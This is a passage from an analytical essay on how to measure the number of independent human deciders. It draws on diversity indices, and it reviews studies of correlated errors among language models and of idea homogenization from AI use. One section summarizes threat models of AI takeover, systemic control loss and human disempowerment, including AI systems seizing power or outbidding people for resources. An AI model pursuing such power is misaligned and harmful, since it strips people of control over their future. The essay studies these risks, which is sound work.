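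The figure of 5.8 million is harder to picture because it is not a count of any actual group. Jost regards q = 1 as special because it weighs each unit exactly by its frequency, without favouring the rare or the common. The base-two logarithm of the effective number at q = 1 is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed, if chosen efficiently, to find out who decides for a randomly chosen person. That average fell from about 33 to about 22 when the bloc formed, because a third of the time the answer is now "the bloc". This makes q = 1 a reasonable choice for tracking gradual change over time. But the result depends heavily on the headcount. With ten times as many people and the same one-third bloc, it would rise to about 27 million.

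The figure of 9 means that two randomly chosen people have a one-in-nine chance of both belonging to the bloc, and so of sharing its mistakes. This figure suits questions about common error. At q = 2, a bloc with a share s limits the effective number to 1/s², so a bloc of half the population limits it to four, however independent everyone else is. The correction for correlation gives the same result here as the correction for unequal shares. Members of the bloc have a correlation of 1 with one another and zero with everyone else, so the average correlation across all pairs is about 1/9, and Kish's ceiling is also 9.

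The world with the one-third bloc scores 9 at q = 2 even though it has 5.3 billion independent people who could object if the bloc went wrong. A world of nine equal blocs has the same score but nobody outside the blocs. If each of those blocs went wrong in its own way, no independent person would be left to object.

None of these figures measures power in an election. Suppose the eight billion people vote on a yes-or-no question, and everyone outside the bloc votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side. Their votes almost cancel out, typically leaving a margin of less than 100,000, so the bloc's 2.7 billion votes decide the result every time. A bloc of one million would also decide it, even though the effective number at q = 2 would then be about 63 million. This smaller example depends on the other voters having no common leaning, since even a slight one would outweigh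 a million votes. Still, it is a reason not to use the same number for judgements and for power.

Ecologists deal with this disagreement between measures by plotting the effective number against q, a curve called a diversity profile. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold use these profiles to compare a coral reef in the western Caribbean in 1996 and 2005. The later survey found three fewer species, but the effective number had risen by two to three species at every q of 1 or more. The reef had lost rare species, and the abundances of its species had become more even. A community whose curve lies wholly above another's is more diverse by every measure in the family. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight one gives to rare species relative to common ones.

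The same can happen with deciders. A world of 100 equal blocs has an effective number of 100 at every q. The world with the one-third bloc has a far higher effective number at q = 1 and a far lower one at q = 2. Whether moving from one world to the other loses plurality depends on whether one cares more about how many people are still outside any bloc or about the danger of one huge shared mistake.

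### Deciders who are partly alike

Leinster and Cobbold's main complaint about standard measures is that they treat different species as having nothing in common, so that six species of barnacle count as much as six dramatically different species. Their remedy is to give every pair of species a similarity between 0 and 1, written Z_ij, and to calculate how *ordinary* each species is:

(Zp)_i = sum over j of Z_ij p_j

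This is the average similarity between a member of species i and a randomly chosen member of the community. The effective number of order q is then

(sum of p_i × (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If different species have a similarity of zero, this reduces to the ordinary Hill number. If all units have equal shares and every pair has the same similarity r, it reduces to Kish's formula for any value of q. Four equal advisers with a similarity of 0.4 again have an effective number of 1.8.

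The method makes the effective number less sensitive to where we draw the line between one unit and another. Leinster and Cobbold imagine three species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, and biologists who then reclassify the largest as two equal species. If the two new species count as wholly different, the effective number at q = infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although nothing in the habitat has changed. With a similarity of 0.9 between them, it rises only to about 1.75, and with a similarity of 1 it would not change. The same property would help in counting copied minds. As the copies diverged, their effective number would rise smoothly from one, reaching two when their average similarity had fallen to about a half.

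Accounting for similarity can also reverse which of two communities ranks as more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold compare butterflies of one subfamily in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treat all species as wholly different, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey at every q. When they give species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey is more diverse for every q above about 1, because most canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. A country with many newspapers under one owner could likewise rank below a country with fewer, separately owned papers.

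Even slight similarity makes the choice of q matter much less. Suppose, in the world with the one-third bloc, any two people who are not both in the bloc have a similarity of 0.01, perhaps because nearly everyone has had some common schooling.

| Order | Others wholly independent | Others with a similarity of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 5.3 billion | 68 |
| q = 1 | 5.8 million | 31 |
| q = 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

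The figures in the billions and millions depend on the people outside the bloc having nothing in common, which is surely false. The figure at q = 2 hardly changes if those people are slightly similar. That is a reason to report it when nobody knows the small correlations, though the people outside the bloc barely affect it. The figure of 68 is also doubtful, because a similarity of 0.001 instead of 0.01 would raise it to nearly 670.

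Leinster and Cobbold argue that diversity is subjective because someone must decide which characteristics matter when measuring similarity. For example, strains of the malaria parasite have almost identical genomes overall, but differ considerably in the small region that determines how the immune system recognises them. For independent deciders, the relevant characteristic is how much two people's judgements would change together for reasons other than the facts. This is much harder to measure than how similar their opinions are.

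### Effective population size

Biologists distinguish between two sizes of a population. The census size is the number of animals or people alive. The *effective population size*, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation by chance at the same rate as the real one. It is usually smaller than the census size.

A herd with unequal numbers of males and females is the standard example. With N_m breeding males and N_f breeding females, the effective size is

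4 × N_m × N_f/(N_m + N_f)

A herd of 10 bulls and 990 cows has a census size of 1,000 but, by Wright's formula, an effective size of about 40. Half of every calf's genes come from its father, so each bull supplies on average 5% of the next generation's genes, while each cow supplies about 0.05%. Squaring all 1,000 shares, adding the squares and taking the reciprocal also gives about 40. Wright's formula is thus the Hill number at q = 2, applied to shares of parenthood. Adding another 1,000 cows would still leave the effective size just under 40, because the ten bulls limit it.

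When a population's size varies over time, its long-run effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of its effective sizes in each generation, which depends most on the smallest sizes. A population with effective sizes of 1,000, 1,000, 10 and 1,000 in four successive generations has a long-run effective size of about 39. Even after numbers recover, gene variants lost in the small generation return only through mutation or migration. Independent judgement might recover faster, unless people had also lost the skills or records they needed to judge for themselves.

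## How loss of plurality differs from disempowerment, dictatorship, world government and lock-in

Disempowerment, dictatorship, world government and lock-in depend on who the deciders are, what they can achieve and whether anyone could undo a change. The effective number of deciders does not measure any of these. People can lose their influence while the number stays high, and billions of people can still think for themselves under a world government.

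### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system tried to seize it. People are disempowered, in the paper's sense, when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the paper's scenario, AI improves step by step, and organisations hand over more and more work to it because it does the work better or more cheaply.

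Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, culture and states now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

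The economy is their most detailed case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complex ones, but AI might replace human thinking across nearly all tasks. Money would then stop going mainly to workers, unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that kept strict human oversight would probably lose to faster rivals. Workers who expected machines to replace them would also have less reason to train, which would make replacement more likely.

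People could also lose influence over culture if AI systems displaced them as artists and even as companions. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, since it would no longer depend on their labour. It might also gain new ways to influence what they think, which would make it harder for them to organise. Losing influence in one area could weaken people's influence in others. For example, companies could use the profits from replacing people to lobby against laws that protect human jobs.

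People might not feel poorer while this happened. Suppose people once received all the income, and their incomes double while the whole economy grows twentyfold. They are twice as rich but now receive only a tenth of the income. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a seemingly wealthy economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

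Neither form of disempowerment requires a fall in the number of deciders. Suppose 1,000 equally large firms, each run independently by its managers, hand all their decisions to AI systems. If different engineers built each system and the systems' errors are unrelated, the effective number stays at 1,000, although none of the deciders is now human. If the firms instead use versions of one model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, Kish's formula gives an effective number of just under 2, so disempowerment would come with a severe loss of plurality.

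In *Merged mind*, plurality is lost without disempowerment. The single mind controls every farm, factory and army on Earth. If it counts as human, humanity has as much influence as ever but only one decider.

### Concentrated power and lost control

Humanity as a whole can lose influence to a few of its members or to machines. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes both possibilities. In *extreme power concentration*, a few people, companies or nations receive most of AI's benefits and use them to gain still more power. In *systemic control loss*, the most powerful groups hand most of their decisions to AI systems because groups that refuse fall behind. Interactions among many systems then determine what happens, and no human is in control. Bales distinguishes both from an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems actively seize power.

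Extreme power concentration leaves fewer independent holders of power, but they are still human. Systemic control loss could leave many holders of power, though few or none would be human. A takeover by one AI system would end both human power and plurality, while a takeover by what Bales calls a "confederacy of systems" might leave several deciders.

Having many deciders helps cause systemic control loss. Bales expects that AI systems would often promote the narrow interests of one group, such as a company's profits, and that intense competition between them could waste resources on wars. A group that saw the danger and stopped using AI might lose out to the others. Each group could therefore make its own choices, and even want everyone to stop, without being able to change the result.

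Bales argues only that these possibilities are plausible enough to deserve study, not that they are likely. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. They might go better if, for instance, new kinds of work keep up the demand for human labour.

AI systems could also gain power without people losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats AI empowerment and human disempowerment as separate ideas and asks what must be true for the first to lead to the second. If an AI system ran a new power station that nobody would otherwise have built, it might gain some power while people got more electricity, and the number of power holders could rise.

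Writers disagree about whether disempowerment includes extinction. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, so in his usage the population can fall to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki list the two as separate outcomes. For them, permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost its influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still be alive and prosperous.

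They add that delegation alone isn't enough to count as disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this test, the eight billion people in *Shared adviser* would not be permanently disempowered if they could change advisers tomorrow, even though they have close to one independent judgement between them today. They might become so later if nobody remembered how to judge whether another adviser was better.

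### The singleton and world government

If competition prevents people from keeping control, one possible remedy is an authority strong enough to restrain all the competitors. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term *singleton* for a world order with such an authority, "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

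According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The pressure on firms and states to hand their decisions to AI seems to be another such problem, since a singleton could set limits that applied to everyone.

A singleton can coexist with a great deal of plurality. Bostrom writes that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policies. In a democratic world republic, eight billion people might still form their own opinions and run their own businesses, churches and newspapers.

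Even a democratic world republic would reduce plurality at the level of states. Many of today's nearly 200 states can refuse to join a war or a shared currency. Under a world republic, one agency would make the final decision on such matters.

Bostrom sees dangers in a singleton. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake it, some of its people can leave, and reformers can copy more successful countries. None of these protections would work in a bad singleton, because there would be nothing outside it. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies to reduce the danger.

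A singleton could also form without any government. Bostrom suggests that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, and he would count them, together with those values, as an agency in a broad sense. *Free agreement* might then be a singleton with eight billion independent deciders, if people agreed about their basic goals and not just about arithmetic. List's conditions for group agency would be harder to meet. If the eight billion never coordinated their actions, treating them as one agent might explain nothing beyond what their separate decisions already explained.

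Plurality can be lost without a singleton. If two emperors each ruled half the world and every subject believed whatever their emperor believed, there would be only two independent deciders, but no singleton, because neither emperor could remove the threat posed by the other. *Copies* would be another example if each copy wanted only its own survival, because there would be no agency above the eight billion rivals.

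Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is the trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The trend is real, but it doesn't show that a singleton will follow, and Bostrom notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make centralised control harder.

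### Dictatorship and stable totalitarianism

Not every dictatorship is totalitarian. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. He quotes the historian Richard Pipes's list of typical features of totalitarianism: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of communications and the armed forces, and a centrally commanded economy.

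A dictator who wants only obedience attacks people's independent power. A totalitarian ruler also attacks their independent judgement, which is why Arendt saw totalitarian rule as an assault on plurality, as she used the word.

No totalitarian regime has wholly succeeded in replacing people's judgement with its own. Caplan writes that people do not want to change their behaviour radically and that some resist even when they believe the threats. Others cannot become what the ideology demands, since an aristocrat can't choose to have been born a worker. The regimes resorted to special prisons and mass murder, and killed more than 100 million civilians. The prisons suggest that many people went on thinking for themselves, because a regime that had replaced everyone's judgement would have had little need to lock up dissenters.

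Even in a dictatorship, one person rarely holds all the power. Svolik (2012), who uses game theory to study dictatorships, points out that rulers face threats both from the masses and from the elites with whom they share power. Some dictators overcome these elites and rule personally for decades. In other dictatorships, leaders change regularly under established rules, as they did in China when he was writing. The test case *Single ruler* is therefore an extreme, and a real dictatorship might have a dozen people whose consent matters.

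No totalitarian regime could leave plurality intact, because such a regime takes independent power from almost everyone. It comes closest to doing so when people obey in public but disagree in private. It is easier to find a case where plurality is lost without totalitarianism. In *Shared adviser*, there is no party, secret police or official ideology, and nobody threatens anyone, yet people think far less independently than they did under Stalin.

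Totalitarianism becomes a much larger risk if it can last. In a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's ended after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to soften or collapse, or whether the world was lucky.

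Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may make them stop believing in the system. A world government would remove this dilemma, because there would be no freer country to learn from or fall behind. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps regimes solve the problem of succession as the main technological danger.

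He therefore disagrees with people who favour world government as protection against global catastrophes. In a later Econlib post (2008), he warns that they could be helping to bring about something worse. He estimates a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves a good deal of guesswork.

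In a comment on the earlier Econlib post, Herb Kahler replied that a world government would also leave a would-be despot without a foreign enemy, which rulers often use to justify extraordinary powers. He thought a planned, constitutional world government would be safer than an empire that emerged by force. Another reader answered that many governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. We can't settle the disagreement from the history of individual countries, because every one of them has had neighbours.

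Whether a regime lasts may depend more on new technology than on its form of government. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, suggests in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might soon allow powerful totalitarian states to make their rule last. It is very uncertain about this and thinks stable totalitarianism is less likely than some other catastrophes it has considered.

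### Lock-in

Stable totalitarianism is one form of *lock-in*, a state in which values, institutions or power arrangements can no longer change, or only with great difficulty. Other forms don't require a tyrant. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists events that might fix the course of the future for a very long time. These include a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new beings, the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways, and institutions enforced by AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). The author isn't confident that these events will happen, but considers them fairly likely within our lifetimes.

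Some of these events are compatible with plurality. For example, thousands of independent settlements might each claim a region of space and defend it so well that no one could ever redraw the borders. The settlers would still make their own decisions about everything else.

Plurality can even cause lock-in. Suppose a group of states signs a treaty that they can amend only unanimously, and each state independently has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible amendment.

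| Number of independent states | Chance that all support the amendment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 200 | Less than one in a billion |

With 200 states, the treaty is practically fixed, although nearly all of them would like to improve it. If all 200 followed the same adviser, the chance of amending it would return to 90%, so a loss of plurality would make change easier. The unanimity rule causes this difficulty, since 200 independent states would almost certainly pass the amendment under a simple majority rule.

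Conversely, a single decider may keep changing its mind. A ruler of the whole world could introduce a new religion one year and abolish it the next, leaving almost nothing fixed except perhaps their own position. That position would be more secure if the ruler were immortal, since no successor would take over. If the ruler could also modify their own mind so that their values never changed, both values and power would be locked in.

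Someone who valued plurality might want to lock it in. For example, an AGI could enforce a constitution that permanently forbids anyone from taking over the world. Shulman's army of copied police could do the same if it upheld a liberal constitution. Future generations would then have billions of independent deciders, but none of them could choose a different arrangement, even for good reasons.

Loss of plurality, unlike lock-in, may be brief. If *Shared adviser* lasted for one weekend, plurality would fall almost to one on Saturday and recover on Monday. If it lasted for a century, recovery might take far longer.

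### The test cases and outcomes compared

The table below compares the six test cases with the four related outcomes. "Singleton" and "lock-in" each cover too many possible worlds to score, so a democratic world republic and the 200-state treaty stand in for them. The human influence column shows how far people can command resources and affect outcomes. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether the world could return to something like its earlier state.

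| Case or outcome | Headcount | Independent judgements | Independent holders of power | Sets of values or ways of life | Human influence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered survivors | 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | 50, if settlements decide collectively | Few at first | Local | Possible over many generations |
| Shared adviser | Eight billion | Close to one | Up to eight billion | One to many | Kept while people can change adviser | Easy at first, harder as skills fade |
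| Single ruler | Eight billion | Up to eight billion | One | Many in private | Almost all held by one person | Possible when the ruler dies |
| Merged mind | Eight billion bodies | One | One | One | Full, if the mind is human | Unknown |
| Free agreement | Eight billion | Eight billion | Eight billion | One on the matter agreed | Full | Nothing to reverse |
| Copies | Eight billion, if each counts | Close to one at first | Up to eight billion | One at first | Full, if the copies are human | Partial as the copies diverge |
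| Gradual disempowerment | Eight billion, unless basic needs go unmet | Up to eight billion people, plus AI systems | Possibly many AI systems, few or no people | Possibly many | Little or none | Increasingly hard |
| Democratic world republic | Eight billion | Up to eight billion | One at the top, many below | Many | Full | By vote, if the constitution allows |
| Stable totalitarianism | Lower if the regime kills many people | Many in private | One ruler or a small elite | Many in private, one in public | Held by the rulers | Very low |
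| Unanimity treaty among 200 states | Eight billion | Up to eight billion | 200, none able to amend it alone | Many | Full, except over the treaty | Very low |

Several of these combinations have no established name. The most familiar of them is *Shared adviser*, in which everyone is alive and free to act but nearly all judgements come from one source. "Homogenization" is too broad a name for this, because it applies equally well to people who reached similar answers separately. The adviser is a singleton only if it can also enforce its will, and its followers are not permanently disempowered while they can realistically replace it.

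There is also no usual term for what happens in *Merged mind*, where humanity keeps all its power but has only one decider left to use it. "Hivemind" describes the resulting group, whether or not its members were ever separate deciders. The version of *Copies* in which each mind seeks only its own survival is stranger still. Billions of rivals hold power but all judge in the same way, so they make the same mistakes and still come into conflict with one another.

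## What has been measured as people and institutions rely on AI

The claim that AI is bringing the world closer to *Shared adviser* has three parts: AI models resemble one another, people who use them become more alike, and society as a whole therefore makes fewer independent decisions. There is good evidence that models share many mistakes. In some experiments, people's stories and ideas also became more similar when they used the same model in the same way. There is much less evidence about society as a whole.

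Many of the studies measure how similar people's or models' words are, which is different from how independent their decisions are. Two people might use different words for a plan they got from the same adviser, or the same words for plans they made separately.

### Shared mistakes among AI models

Kohli tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three sets of 1,000 language puzzles. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the better of two explanations for a short story. A hundred people had already answered each puzzle, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority's.

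| Puzzles | Average error correlation | Effective number of the nine models | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best single model | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column gives the prediction for nine independent models with the same individual error patterns, with some allowance for harder puzzles. On MNLI, the panel fell 22 percentage points short of this prediction and did no better than its best member. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 2.6.

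Even agreement among all nine models was weak evidence that an answer was right. They gave the same answer to 319 MNLI puzzles, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people who oversee AI systems can easily mistake such agreement for confirmation.

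Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation between two models from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between two from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the question made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more alike, and their effective number fell to 1.94.

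A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Yet the majority verdict matched the final labels 95% of the time, and no single judge did better.

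That 95% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted the original label without human review whenever a majority of the judges agreed with it. But an expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned only 12, and none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. Product facts are less ambiguous than Kohli's puzzles, which may be why unanimity was more reliable here.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

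| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The 60% leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student prize essay, misreads it as meaning that leading models share 60% of their errors.

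Random guessing is also a weak standard of comparison. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who made mistakes would often choose the same ones too. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The same doubts apply to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong.

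Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for who made the models. This may be partly because accurate models miss only the questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect shared errors to disappear as models improve.

Models can make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same texts or on one another's output. When they do, they are not independent deciders, even if rival companies run them.

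### The same measure applied to people

People also make some of the same mistakes, so a low effective number for models means little without a human comparison. Kohli calculated an effective number for people by drawing ten human answers per puzzle from the hundred available. Solving Kish's formula with the results gives the correlation between people and, from that, the highest effective number any crowd of them could reach.

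| Puzzles | Effective number of ten people | Implied correlation | Ceiling for people | Ceiling for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5.79 | 0.08 | 12 | 2.6 |
| SNLI | 4.78 | 0.12 | 8 | 2.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 4.03 | 0.16 | 6 | 3.0 |

Ten people have a slight advantage over nine models, but nine people would still have effective numbers of about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

By this measure, all of humanity would count as at most twelve independent judges on MNLI, even if nobody had ever used AI. The answers are correlated because some puzzles are harder than others. Kohli's method draws the ten answers to each puzzle at random, so none of them can influence another. The limit therefore does not mean that there are only twelve independent human deciders.

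Suppose people disagree with the majority 10% of the time on half the puzzles and 40% of the time on the other half. The correlation between two people's errors is then 0.12 and the ceiling is about 8, even though everyone thinks for themselves. An ambiguous sentence affects all its readers, as fine weather affected all the jurors.

The effective number for models is therefore informative only when compared with the number for people. The models' correlation is almost five times the human one on MNLI, but only twice the human one on AlphaNLI. Ambiguity can't explain most of the difference on MNLI, because the models' effective number was only 2.67 even on the puzzles where at least 80% of people agreed.

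However, the comparison is biased in favour of people. The human majority defines the right answer, so a misconception that most people share counts as correct, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. The human correlation therefore leaves out the most widely shared human mistakes. A fairer test would use questions whose answers do not depend on a vote.

### Similar words and similar ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 AI models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

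Some responses shared the same wording. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models both produced the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to judging a similarity of 0.8 against that baseline, because any two sensible responses to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to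 three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated responses suggests. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the unrelated responses only as a guide to the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons (the Hill number at q = 1) was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when they excluded responses that listed several metaphors. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reflecting human habits. The researchers tried to check this by paying people to write metaphors, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

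Other studies do compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed five datasets and found that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five. In one dataset, 42 Dutch students produced 774 ideas for unusual uses of objects and GPT-3 produced 781. Comparing one model with 42 people is relevant if everyone would ask the same model, but not if they would ask many different ones.

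Simple changes to the request can make responses more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the most predictable metaphor, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the responses they could classify, down from 48%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the extra variety may have been in the wording.

### People who write and think with AI

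In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers access to AI-generated plot ideas. These writers' stories were rated more creative than unaided stories but were also more similar to one another, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026).

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI assistance raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. Hatmi cites these figures as coming from 379 experimental conditions, but the paper's own count is 127 effect sizes. The diversity result rests on only six comparisons, with 1,017 participants in total, so it is much less certain than the size of the whole review suggests.

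The way people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked participants to write very short stories or invent explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. Some worked alone, some edited a model's draft, and some wrote a draft that the model finished. For comparison, the researchers collected answers the model wrote by itself, as if users had simply copied them.

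The copied answers had the highest quality and the least diversity. Answers that the person and the model both contributed to were more diverse than the copied ones but less diverse than those people wrote alone. More back-and-forth and a mix of models and personas preserved more of the diversity.

Nguyen and colleagues then calculated what would happen as more people adopted the model. They measured diversity as the average dissimilarity between two randomly chosen answers. If a share x of people use the model, the diversity of everyone's answers is

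D(x) = (1−x)² × D_alone + x² × D_AI + 2x(1−x) × D_between

where D_alone is the average dissimilarity between two unaided answers, D_AI that between two assisted answers, and D_between that between one of each. The quantity 1/(1−D) is then Leinster and Cobbold's effective number at q = 2, though it counts answers rather than deciders. With invented values of 0.9 for D_alone and D_between and 0.5 for D_AI, the results are as follows.

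| Share of people using the model | Diversity | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 8 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 |

In this example, the first quarter of the population to adopt the model reduces diversity by less than 0.03, while the last quarter reduces it by 0.175. A study of early adopters could therefore miss most of the eventual loss. Early adoption could even increase diversity if assisted answers differ from unaided answers more than unaided answers differ from one another.

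The adoption curve was calculated, not observed in a population taking up the model. The calculation assumes that people who write without AI are unaffected by those who use it. In reality, they would read stories written with AI and might imitate them or try to be different. The calculation also leaves out a finding from earlier research, which Nguyen and colleagues mention, that people's work remained more similar after they stopped using AI.

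AI assistance does not always reduce variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by generating 300 plots from ten AI personas. Writers given these plots wrote stories about as varied as those of unaided writers. When each writer received only one plot, there was some evidence that the stories were more varied.

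This result is more encouraging for literature than for plurality. If one company wrote the ten personas and ran them on one model, the stories would vary in the same way as the lives of people in *Shared adviser* who receive personalised advice. The writers still chose what to do with the plots, so they remained partly independent, but the variety of the stories does not measure how independent they were.

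### Decisions that follow the advice

The most direct test of dependence on AI is to change its advice while keeping the facts the same, then see whether people's decisions change. Hatmi describes a preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026) that comes close to this test. Among 1,372 participants, correct AI advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 14 points. Participants became more confident in both cases.

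If both figures start from the same unaided accuracy, replacing correct advice with incorrect advice would add at least 39 wrong answers per 100. This is much stronger evidence of dependence than similarity between texts. According to Hatmi, 79.8% of participants followed the AI when it was wrong. That figure probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because some participants might have chosen the same wrong answer without advice. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would trust AI as much when making major personal decisions, such as whether to marry or take out a mortgage.

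AI can mislead professionals too. Hatmi cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. AI raised the quality of their work by 40% on tasks it could do well, but lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. The drop suggests that many consultants accepted bad advice, though it does not show that they all made the same mistake.

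The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from chess. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert (2024) of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved individually, but their opening moves became more alike. Opening moves are decisions, so this evidence goes beyond convergence in wording. Some of the convergence may have come from players learning which openings are better. But many openings are about equally good for most players, so learning probably doesn't explain all of it.

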